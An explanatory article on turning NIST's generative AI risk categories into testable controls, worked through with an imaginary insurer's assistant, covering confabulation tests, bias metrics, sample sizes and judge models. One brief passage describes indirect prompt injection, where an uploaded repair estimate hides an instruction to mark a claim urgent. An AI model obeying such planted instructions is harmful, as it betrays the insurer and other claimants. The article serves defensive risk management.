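# Turning generative AI risk categories into testable controls, and the risks those controls cannot reach

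## The twelve risk categories and what makes a control testable

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video by imitating patterns in the material used to train it. Many organisations rent or download a model from the organisation that trained it, the provider, and use it in their own products or work. These organisations are called deployers. Managing the risks usually begins with a list of what can go wrong, such as false answers, leaked personal data or unfair treatment of some customers. The list gives a deployer names for the risks, but to find out whether any of them is under control, the deployer also needs a test that the system could fail.

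### The NIST profile

One such list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST produce a generative AI companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the companion in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), or the NIST profile for short. NIST uses "profile" to mean a document that applies the general framework to one setting or technology. Both the framework and the profile are voluntary.

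NIST lists twelve categories of risk for which it saw evidence in 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The last column below shows a possible grouping that NIST suggests in a footnote.

| Category | Short definition | NIST's possible grouping |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
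| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence, also called hallucination | Model |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement, hateful material, or advice on self-harm and crime | Model |
| Data privacy | Leakage, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal or sensitive data | Model, misuse and societal |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing needed to train and run models | Societal |
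| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Amplified social bias, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output | Model |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally entangled with it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Cheaper production of content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
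| Information security | Easier cyberattacks with AI's help, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected material, or exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Easier production of abusive imagery, including synthetic sexual images of children and intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
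| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models or software that a deployer cannot trace, or that nobody vetted properly | Model |

The first public draft already listed twelve risks, and NIST asked readers whether to group them further along these lines. The grouping is rough, so the footnote is a sensible place for it. Data privacy falls under all three headings, and over-reliance counts as misuse, although someone who believes a wrong answer has not misused anything in the ordinary sense.

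NIST drew on a public online working group that limited itself to four concerns: governance (who decides and who answers for it), content provenance (tracing where content came from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. NIST's suggested actions mostly address those four, so they cover some of the twelve categories more thoroughly than others.

The 2024 text still appears to be current. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, listed the July 2024 profile and no successor, and said the general framework was under revision. That revision was still in progress in August. One of its aims, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework, is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed. The instruction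 concerns the general framework, not the profile. If NIST applies it to the profile too, information integrity, environmental impacts and perhaps harmful bias are the categories most likely to change. Deployers would then have less to redo if they had built their controls around the harms themselves rather than NIST's headings.

Meanwhile, NIST has moved towards helping organisations write their own tests. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft, NIST AI 200-2, that sets out a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

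Some newer documents use "SI", for superintelligence, in place of "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to make this change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US bank regulator, says in a footnote to its guidance for bank examiners (OCC (2026)) that "Super Intelligence" covers the technologies formerly called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities, so the term does not mark a new class of system. NIST's general framework keeps its old name for now, and NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still links to it as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

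### Who does what, and who can see what

There are often other parties between the provider and the deployer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language models and separates four groups. Providers supply the trained model and decide when to release it. Integrators build the software around it, such as the instructions it receives and the search tool that feeds it documents. Deployers set policy and place the system in a workflow, and overseers check the other three groups. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and a deployer that builds its own application is also the integrator.

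The division of duties among AI developers, deployers and users remains unsettled. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying these responsibilities among the work still to do.

What a deployer can check depends on its access. With a hosted interface, the deployer sends text to the provider's computers and receives text back. It can run only outside tests, which use a model's inputs and outputs without its weights, training data or internal records. That still allows a good deal. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the case of a clinical question put to a model ten times, where the answers fall into three groups by meaning, of seven, two and one. The entropy of that split, a measure of how scattered the answers are, is

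−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80,

against 0 if all ten had agreed and about 1.10 for an even three-way split. A high value is a warning that the model may be making things up, and the deployer can compute it without seeing inside the model. The method misses any error that the model repeats consistently: ten identical wrong answers score 0.

Some providers let deployers download the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A deployer with the weights can examine the model's internal states as it answers and, more practically, keep the version it tested. When the deployer uses a hosted interface instead, the provider may update the weights, safety layers or standing instructions after release, while the deployer changes its own prompts and documents. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the system a regulator inspects may therefore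 differ from the one running a week later.

Model weights do not come with information about what went into the training data, what the provider filtered out, which tests the model failed before release, or what the provider changed afterwards. The provider keeps this in its internal records, and deployers rarely see more of it than the provider chooses to disclose. NIST lists poor visibility into training data among the reasons generative AI risks are hard to estimate.

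### An insurer's assistant

An imaginary insurer sells home and motor policies and has built an assistant on a hosted model. The assistant answers customers' questions using policy documents, which the insurer's software finds and passes to the model with each question. It also drafts letters, which staff read before they go out, and sorts incoming claims so that handlers see the urgent ones first. The insurer wrote the model's instructions, chose the documents and decided which outputs a person checks. The model's provider chose the training data and may replace the model next month.

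Several of NIST's categories show up as ordinary accidents at the insurer. The assistant tells a customer that the policy covers a burst pipe when it does not (confabulation). A draft letter contains another claimant's address (data privacy). Claims written in imperfect English end up lower in the queue than the same claims in fluent English (harmful bias). Someone uploads a repair estimate containing a hidden instruction to mark the claim as urgent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection (information security). After a few months of good drafts, staff sign the letters without reading them (human-AI configuration). Weapons information has little to do with the insurer's business, so the insurer can reasonably document why it does not test for that risk.

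Some of these accidents need stricter controls than others. The OCC advises bank examiners to consider consequences before technical sophistication, since a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model confined to internal drafting. The same reasoning applies to the claims assistant. Sorting claims may need the tightest control of all its jobs, even though it is the least impressive and produces only a place in a queue. Someone who reads a bad letter might catch the mistake, but a family in a flooded house whose claim sits at the bottom of the queue would not know why nobody has called.

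### From an aim to a testable control

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a filter that blocks bank account numbers or the rule that a person reads every letter. "Reduce confabulation" is an aim, not a control. The insurer meets it if the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 29%, and if nobody measures the share, nobody can show that the insurer missed it. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that AI tools may produce fewer false answers than before, but that polished and confident wording makes the remaining ones harder to catch, and that people who trust a tool more check it less.

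A testable control has six parts. The numbers in the insurer's version are for illustration.

| Part | What it settles | The insurer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Observable property | What counts as a failure | An answer contains a statement about cover, deadlines or payments that the customer's policy does not support |
| Procedure | How to look for it | Each month, and after any known change to the system, staff put 400 randomly chosen recent customer questions to the assistant; two claims handlers check every answer against the policy |
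| Threshold | What result is good enough | At most 4 failing answers in 400 |
| Record | What someone could inspect later | Questions, answers, marks, date, model version, instructions and document set |
| Owner | Who answers for the control | The head of customer claims |
| Action on failure | What happens next | The assistant stops answering questions about cover and passes them to staff until a new sample passes |

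Defining the observable property takes careful thought. NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated false content and also includes answers that stray from the prompt or contradict what the model wrote earlier. Chaturvedi and colleagues drop confidence from the definition, because a model may hedge a well-supported claim and state an unsupported one without hedging. Their definition is better for a test because two claims handlers can usually agree on whether a policy supports a statement, but would find it much harder to agree on how confident the statement sounds.

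Someone has to choose a control's threshold and justify it. Software can score each answer from 0 to 1 by how far a set of reference documents supports it. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the documents support three of an answer's four claims, so it scores 0.75. That is below the deployment's cut-off of 0.85, so a person reviews the answer. A higher cut-off sends more good answers to review and a lower one lets more bad answers through, so the right level depends on how serious each kind of mistake is in that deployment. The review therefore treats the cut-off as a decision about accountability and calls for the reasons to be recorded. The insurer's limit of 4 in 400 is a separate decision, which determines whether the whole system passes rather than whether a single answer needs review.

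Four failures in 400 is a rate of 1%, but meeting that limit doesn't show that the true rate is 1% or lower, because another sample might have turned up more failures. If the questions are a fair random sample, four failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. An insurer that needs to be confident of staying below 1% has to set a stricter limit or draw a larger sample, and it should decide on both the limit and the sample size before it sees the results.

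The record, the owner and the action keep a test result useful after the day of the test. Without the model version on file, nobody can tell whether last month's pass applies to this month's model. The OCC uses "assurance" to mean evidence that controls *continue* to work, which a single pass at launch cannot provide.

### Three questions about one harm

A deployer that asks whether a risk is under control may have any of three questions in mind, and they call for different evidence.

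One example is enough to show that a system can produce a particular harm, such as a tester getting the assistant to reveal another customer's address. A failed attempt proves much less, because the next tester may be more inventive. NIST notes that systems that block certain requests may still give harmful answers to less explicit or novel prompts.

To estimate how often the system gives a wrong answer in its own use, the insurer needs a sample of questions that resembles its real traffic. Clever attacks are poor evidence of this rate because few customers will ever try one. If 300 random questions produce no failures, the true rate could still be close to 1%. At 10,000 questions a month, that would mean about a hundred wrong answers. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. Sampling estimates the likelihood, but the insurer has to judge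 how much worse it is to misstate flood cover than the office's opening hours.

One question is what the provider did before the model reached us: whether it had permission to use the books it trained on, whether it removed personal data, and how much energy the training took. Outside tests can address the other two questions but seldom settle this one. Two models could give the same answers to all 400 of the insurer's questions even if one provider had licensed its training texts and the other had copied them without permission.

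## How framework documents turn a category into a control

NIST's profile contains just over 200 suggested actions. Each has a code, such as MS-2.5-003, which shows which of the four functions of NIST's general framework it belongs to: Govern, Map, Measure or Manage. NIST also tags each action with risk categories, so a deployer can look up confabulation and find the actions NIST suggests for it.

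The deployer still has to build the controls. NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds before approving a system, keeping a history of test results, and deciding in advance what would justify switching a system off. It lists these as separate actions under three headings and gives no numbers for any of them. The risk tags are also incomplete. NIST tags the action on thresholds with confabulation, weapons information and dangerous content, but not with bias, privacy or intellectual property. None of the three actions under the heading for measuring privacy risk carries the data privacy tag, although one of them recommends attacking the system to see whether it reveals training data. A deployer that filters by the privacy tag will miss that action, so someone has to read the whole list at least once.

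### The translation, step by step

The insurer's staff, for example, have stopped reading the letters they sign. Seven steps lead from NIST's name for this problem to a control. The numbers are again illustrative.

1. **Category.** Human-AI configuration (here, over-reliance).
2. **Harm in this use.** A letter states too low a settlement, the person who should have caught the mistake signs it, and the customer accepts less than the policy owes.
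3. **Measurable property.** The share of letters containing a known error that staff correct or send back.
4. **Procedure.** Each month a supervisor slips 50 letters with one planted error each into the ordinary review queue, and pulls back any that someone signs before they reach the post.
5. **Threshold.** Staff catch at least 45 of the 50.
6. **Record.** The letters, the planted errors, who reviewed each one and for how long, and the version of the assistant.
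7. **Response to failure.** A second person reads every letter that mentions a payment until a new round passes, and the head of customer claims checks how many letters each reviewer has to get through in an hour.

Skipping the second step is easy because the category already sounds like a description of the harm, but it can lead to measuring the wrong thing. An insurer that went straight from "over-reliance" to a measurement might survey staff on how much they trust the assistant, and learn little about whether wrong letters go out. NIST suggests tracking how often people override a system's decisions, which is closer to what the insurer needs to know. A low override rate is hard to interpret, though, since staff may leave drafts alone because the drafts are good or because nobody reads them. The insurer can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors in some drafts and checking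 whether staff catch them.

One category usually covers several harms, and each needs its own control. When no measurable property can be found, NIST suggests recording the risk anyway and explaining why it can't be measured.

### Four of NIST's actions, rewritten for the insurer

The table below turns one suggested action for each of four categories into a control. The record and the owner are as before.

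| NIST's action, in short | Property | Procedure | Threshold | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confabulation** (MS-2.5-003): verify sources and citations, before launch and afterwards | Every clause that an answer cites exists in the customer's policy and supports the sentence citing it | Software looks up each clause before the answer goes out; each month two claims handlers check 200 cited sentences for support | No missing clauses; at most 2 unsupported sentences in 200 | Software blocks the answer; above 2, the assistant may only quote clauses, not paraphrase them |
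| **Harmful bias** (MS-2.11-002): measure performance across demographic groups | The assistant marks the same share of truly urgent claims as urgent, whether the English is fluent or imperfect | Each quarter, handlers who cannot see the assistant's marks judge the urgency of a random sample from each group | A gap of at most 5 percentage points | Handlers sort all claims themselves until a new sample passes |
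| **Data privacy** (MP-4.1-001): monitor output periodically and address any exposure | No letter contains personal data about someone unconnected with the claim | Software compares the names, addresses and account numbers in each letter with the claim file; each month testers try to draw out the details of invented claimants | No stray details | Staff hold the letter, switch off document search and check earlier letters |
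| **Intellectual property** (MG-3.1-004): review training data, and act on outputs that reproduce it | No draft repeats 40 or more consecutive words from a protected text in a comparison set | Software compares each draft with rivals' policy wordings and trade manuals | No unexplained matches | The legal team clears the passage or staff rewrite it |

For confabulation, NIST's wording is "review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs" (GAI is generative AI). That could mean checking that a source exists, which software can do, or checking that it supports the claim, which takes judgement because an answer can cite a real clause for something the clause does not say. NIST gives no number of citations to check and no limit on bad ones. An answer without citations has nothing to verify, so the assistant could pass more easily by citing less. The insurer therefore needs both this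 control and its monthly test of 400 questions.

The action on bias is much longer and names several measures of fairness to apply "where appropriate". These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in fluent English, of which 100 are urgent, and 200 arrive in imperfect English, of which 40 are urgent. The assistant marks 100 of the fluent claims as urgent, 90 of them correctly, and 20 of the others, all correctly.

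| | Fluent English | Imperfect English |
|---|---|---|
| Claims marked urgent | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Truly urgent claims marked urgent | 90 of 100 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The assistant satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal shares in the first row, but badly fails equal opportunity, which requires equal shares in the second. NIST lists both and leaves the choice to the organisation. The insurer's control uses equal opportunity because the harm is an unnoticed emergency, and half of the emergencies reported in imperfect English go unnoticed in this example. NIST also leaves open how to define the groups, how large a gap matters, and how many claims it takes to detect one.

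The privacy action, by contrast, is so short that a literal reading would make a poor test. A detector for personal data would flag every letter, since every letter properly contains the recipient's address, so the test should check whose data it is. "Periodic" monitoring is also too slow for letters, because a monthly check finds a leak after the letter has been delivered. The invented claimants come from *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), which recommends planting fictitious names and record numbers in a system's documents and then trying to extract them. If one turns up where it shouldn't, the tester knows that it leaked, and no real person has lost any privacy.

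The insurer cannot carry out the first half of NIST's action on intellectual property because the provider holds the training data. The second half concerns outputs that reproduce that data, which the insurer cannot reliably recognise without knowing what the model was trained on. The insurer's control instead checks outputs against texts the insurer can identify, which makes it testable but narrower than NIST's action. It would catch copying from a repair manual the insurer holds but miss copying from a magazine nobody thought to include. The 40-word cut-off also misses close paraphrase, and a court could still find that a shorter match infringes copyright.

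### What published translations add

Zhou gives deployers most of the missing procedures for six kinds of risk: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and misuse. For each, the framework lists types of test, the part of the software to test, and how much of the work can be automated. Testing for factual errors, for instance, requires a "golden set" of questions with answers or required facts prepared by experts. Software can check many of the answers, but experts still need to review those on unfamiliar subjects.

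Two of these categories would catch faults that the insurer might miss if it worked only from NIST's headings. In one, Zhou counts a true answer as a failure if it leaves out something vital. For example, "Your policy covers burst pipes" may be correct, but a customer whose house has stood empty for two months also needs to hear about the exclusion for unoccupied homes. The other category is instability. To test for it, the team reruns a fixed set of important cases whenever the model, the instructions, the search method or a large part of the document collection changes. The new answers must satisfy the same conditions as the old ones, though the wording can differ. When testers find a successful attack, they add it to the set so that they can catch the weakness if it returns.

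Zhou built the framework from published research, health-sector guidance and experience with an assistant for clinical research software, without a systematic review. The framework has no category for copyright or environmental harm. Zhou leaves thresholds and decision rules to each organisation, but warns that even good tests may change nothing without them.

Morgan (2026) proposes a "control stack" for handling the results. One layer gives each control an owner, a schedule for checking it and links to evidence, and marks it as supported, partially supported or unsupported. This is more useful than a spreadsheet in which every control has a tick. The insurer could reserve "supported" for a control that passed its last scheduled test on the current version of the assistant, and downgrade it to "partially supported" when the provider replaces the model. A rule that staff must read every letter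 would be unsupported until someone tested whether they do. The paper is conceptual and does not try the scheme on a working system.

Each control also has to be assigned to an organisation. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. By that principle, the provider would review training data and the insurer would check letters against claim files. The profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly for developers of large models and does not give all the guidance that a particular industry would need. It recommends setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and, like NIST, tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure.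 Deployers can also use it to decide what to ask a provider.

### Security controls

Security teams already have a detailed catalogue of controls. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists security and privacy measures for US federal information systems, each with its own code. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, used the catalogue in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. *SAFE-AI* then matches each threat it takes from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems, with controls for four parts of a system: its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data.

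One of their threats, the disclosure of sensitive information, covers the insurer's stray address. An attacker might write a prompt that makes the assistant reveal information from a document store or another user. Kressel and colleagues list control AC-06, "least privilege", for all four parts of the system. It means giving people and software only the access they need. The insurer could apply it by letting the assistant open only the file of the customer it is serving, so it has no other customer's address to leak. This may work better than any filter on the letters.

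SAFE-AI also states the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. For disclosure, complex systems have many possible leaks and nobody can be sure of finding them all, so monitoring has to continue. A residual-risk column would improve most frameworks. When the model comes from an outside service, Kressel and colleagues treat its security controls as typically "hybrid", meaning that the customer implements some parts and inherits others from the provider. The customer must establish exactly which parts are its own. Kressel and colleagues supply interview questions for assessors to ask system owners.

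SAFE-AI excludes fairness, explainability and reliability, so an assistant could pass a full SAFE-AI assessment and still misstate flood cover to every customer who asked. The mapping dates from April 2025, and MITRE has kept expanding ATLAS since then, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, so a deployer that starts from SAFE-AI needs to check for newer attacks.

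NIST's own answer is a series of control overlays, each of which adapts the existing catalogue to one technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves to the organisation, such as how often to run a scan. These values could supply the numbers missing from the profile, but there are few so far. An outline from NIST (2026) lists 11 sample controls for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. NIST plans to add discussion to all 11, but a recommended value only to the control on vulnerability scanning.

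The overlays are late as well. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026, the target had moved to between April and June. A volume on generative AI would follow, and the whole series would be final in 2027 if resources allowed. In October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as its newest document. The generative AI volume will cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so the insurer is unlikely to find a test for bias in it.

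### Ready-made tests

Two projects went further and supplied the tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann et al., 2024) interpreted the broad principles of the European Union's AI Act as technical requirements, matched them to public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) where suitable ones existed, and tested 12 language models. It had no reliable way to score explainability. The benchmarks available for privacy and copyright covered only a small part of what those words mean in law, so a good score on them is weak evidence of compliance.

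MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released AILuminate in December 2024. It tests chat systems with prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy, intellectual property and unqualified specialist advice. MLCommons published half of its 24,000 prompts for practice and kept the other half hidden so that developers could not train their systems on them. Language models, called judge models, check whether each response breaks the rules. The system then gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", based mostly on how its rate of violations compares with that of reference models. AILuminate therefore has thresholds, but its prompts are single messages, so it cannot detect a system that breaks the rules only after repeated persuasion. It also doesn't test for ordinary factual errors or unequal treatment in decisions.

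NIST suggests looking at benchmark results when choosing a model to build on, which is a sensible use of both projects. The insurer could rule out a model with a poor grade, but it would still need to run its own tests on a model with a good one, because neither suite tests models with the insurer's policies, instructions or customers.

### Crosswalks

A large company may have to follow several frameworks at once, many of which contain similar requirements in different words. A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one document with those of another. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists with controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and the EU AI Act. If the insurer is worried about hidden instructions in repair estimates, it can look up prompt injection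 and find the related controls in a framework it already follows. It may find that it has half of these controls in place and has never considered the rest.

A match between a framework entry and a control can establish little about how an AI system behaves. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) pairs the entries in NIST's profile with controls from a commercial-sector catalogue. It matches the entry on understanding, managing and documenting an organisation's legal requirements for AI with control CPL-01, under which "mechanisms exist" for identifying and implementing legal requirements. It gives the relationship as "intersects with" and the strength as 5, both of which describe how far the two texts overlap. The insurer could have the mechanism, and the match could be accurate, while the assistant regularly breaks the law.

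A chain of crosswalks is even weaker evidence of coverage than a single one, because if A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, A and C may still have nothing in common. An organisation that meets framework C therefore cannot assume it is covered for A just because one crosswalk links A to B and another links B to C.

Besides a crosswalk, deployers need a link from each control to a test that it can pass or fail. *MITRE / ATLAS*, an entry in the catalogue of LatticeFlow AI, which helped to build COMPL-AI, reports 84 attack techniques and 32 mitigations in ATLAS. The entry's space for tests reads "No evaluation mapping defined yet."

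### Whether a score measures the named risk

A control's test may measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued this in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrowing from the social sciences. Fairness, quality and risk are constructs, which nobody can observe directly. A tester has to measure something observable instead, and the score has construct validity only if that measure captures the intended construct. For example, courts in the United States have used software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The data behind such tools record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol, so a tool can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime.

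The insurer's bias control has the same weakness. It compares the assistant's marks with the judgement of claims handlers, which stands in for true urgency. If the handlers also take claims written in imperfect English less seriously, they will underrate the same claims as the assistant. The test will then show no gap, even though the family in the flooded house is still at the bottom of the queue.

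Published benchmarks often have this kind of problem. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many of the benchmarks vaguely defined the ability or risk they were meant to measure, or used tasks that represented it poorly. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. NIST has similar doubts about pre-launch tests, warning that a model's score on an exam designed for people does not guarantee that it is reliable in that field, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real use.

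I think scores can still be useful for something as hard to define as bias, and so do the objectors. Jacobs and Wallach, for example, set out ways to test validity. NIST also suggests that organisations demonstrate construct validity for each measure they use before launch, and document its errors and biases.

 The insurer can run checks of this kind without much machinery:

- **Compare the score with a second measure of the same thing.** For urgency, the insurer could look at which households needed emergency accommodation within a week. That does not depend on how anybody read the claim form. If the assistant and the handlers both missed those claims more often when the English was imperfect, the original test was hiding the bias.
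- **Break the system on purpose.** With the policy documents removed from a test copy of the assistant, the score for supported citations should collapse. If it barely moves, it was measuring something else, perhaps how official the answers sound.
- **Look for links that should not exist.** If longer answers score better whether or not they are right, the markers are probably rewarding length.
- **See whether the score predicts anything.** Months with bad results should tend to lead to more upheld complaints about wrong advice.

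A measure that fails any of these checks needs repair, and passing them all is a reason to trust it more, at least for this assistant and these customers. The checks don't establish which kind of fairness the insurer owes its customers. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both be measured perfectly and still lead to opposite conclusions about the same queue of claims, so the insurer has to choose between them and record its reasons before it can judge whether its score is good.

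## Tests against known answers: confabulation

Confabulation is one of the easier categories for a deployer to test, because someone can usually look up the right answer. If the assistant tells a customer that a burst pipe is covered, a claims handler at the insurer can check the customer's policy. A tester can compare an answer with a prewritten answer key, a supplied document, the sources the answer cites, or the model's other answers to the same question.

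| Compare the answer with | Score | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An answer key | Accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions; wrong-answer rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions | Errors on subjects outside the key, and mistakes in the key |
| A supplied document | Support = claims the document supports ÷ all claims in the answer | Mistakes in the document, and facts the answer leaves out |
| The sources it cites | Existence = citations that lead to a real source ÷ all citations; citation support = cited statements the source supports ÷ all cited statements | False statements without a citation, and sources that are out of date |
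| The model's other answers | Semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i | A false answer that the model repeats every time |

A tester using an answer key also has to count refusals. An assistant that gets 90 of 100 questions right and declines the other ten is much safer than one that gets 90 right and makes up answers to the rest, but both have an accuracy of 90%.

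When the assistant searches for documents before it answers, it can find the wrong ones. If the software fetches last year's policy wording and the model summarises it faithfully, the answer scores a perfect 1 for support but is still false. Zhou therefore recommends checking whether the system fetched and cited the right documents, as well as whether the answer agrees with them. The insurer can then work out whether to repair the search or the model.

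Testers can compute semantic entropy, which was 0.80 for the ten clinical answers, without an answer key or a document. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in answer to a question about the capital of France. If a provider doesn't reveal how probable each answer was, the tester can use the share of answers in each group instead, which worked about as well.

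Across 30 combinations of model and task, the method scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one has the higher entropy about 79% of the time. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69. The models tested were from 2023. A score of 0.79 leaves many errors undetected, so the insurer could use the method to choose answers for review, but not to certify them.

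Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does, to mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They treat errors that a model learned from bad data as a separate problem. The method also raises false alarms. One model sometimes gave the full date on which a broadcaster's digital service began and sometimes only the year, and the sorting step counted these as different answers.

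A cut-off borrowed from another system may not work the same way in the insurer's, because systems can scale entropy differently. The ten clinical answers fell into three groups, so Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the answers' entropy by the maximum for three groups (ln 3) and get 0.73. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by the maximum for the number of samples, which for ten answers (ln 10) gives 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same answers would fail under the first method and pass under the second.

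Letters take more work to test because each makes several claims. In a test on computer-written biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The insurer could do the same with its draft letters, but this would take many more calls to the model.

### How many questions are enough

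The insurer's monthly test puts 400 questions to the assistant and allows four failures. Suppose the insurer wants to show that the true failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent questions produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. The insurer needs 299 questions without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%.

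Small tests that find no errors are therefore easy to overrate. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* describes using a language model to classify abstracts about possible Alzheimer's treatments. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand, found no invented evidence, and took this as confirmation that their instructions worked. Finding none in 50 cases is still compatible with a true confabulation rate of nearly 6%.

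A test that allows some failures needs a larger sample.

| Failures allowed | Questions needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 4 | 913 |

If the insurer wants to keep its limit of four failures, it should ask 913 questions. With 400, it could not allow any failures. The larger test is also fairer to a good system. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would pass the 913-question test about half the time, but would answer 299 questions without a failure only about 22% of the time. If a decent assistant fails the test most months, staff will probably stop taking it seriously.

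These figures hold only if the questions are independent and resemble the ones customers ask. Ten rewordings of a question about burst pipes are closer to one case than to ten. Leaving out a subject distorts the result more. Suppose a tenth of real questions concern homes that have stood empty, and the assistant gets 20% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the rest. Its true failure rate is about 2.2%. If staff write the test questions and forget about empty homes, then more than half the time the assistant will answer all 299 correctly and the insurer will report a failure rate below 1%.

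After launch, the insurer can avoid this by sampling from its logs. Before launch, Zhou suggests a shadow deployment, in which the system answers real questions but nobody acts on the answers. The insurer may also want extra questions about empty homes to measure that error rate properly. If it adds them, it has to weight each subject by its share of real traffic when it calculates the overall error rate.

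### When a model does the marking

Two claims handlers are unlikely to read 3,000 answers a month, so the insurer may turn to a judge model. The judge will miss some wrong answers and flag some good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. The share of all answers that it flags is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

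Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 8% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated error rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.80, or 3.75%. In 1,000 answers, about 38 are wrong and the judge catches 32 of them, but it also flags 48 good answers. Most of the flags are therefore false alarms, and an insurer that reported 8% would overstate its error rate by more than a factor of two.

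The correction depends heavily on specificity. If the true figure were 0.93, the same 8% would imply an error rate of about 1.3%, and at 0.97 it would imply about 6.1%. To estimate specificity to within two percentage points, the insurer would need people to identify roughly 450 good answers for the judge to mark. The answers should come from the insurer's own assistant, because a judge that is reliable on trivia may be poor at policy exclusions. If the judge flags fewer than 5% of answers in this example, the formula gives a negative error rate, which means either that the specificity figure is wrong or that errors are too rare for this judge to measure.

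Published results on judge models seldom include the numbers needed for this formula. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about the researcher's own life, a subject for which the researcher could provide a very reliable answer key. Judge models identified known errors with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, so a tester cannot calculate specificity from it alone.

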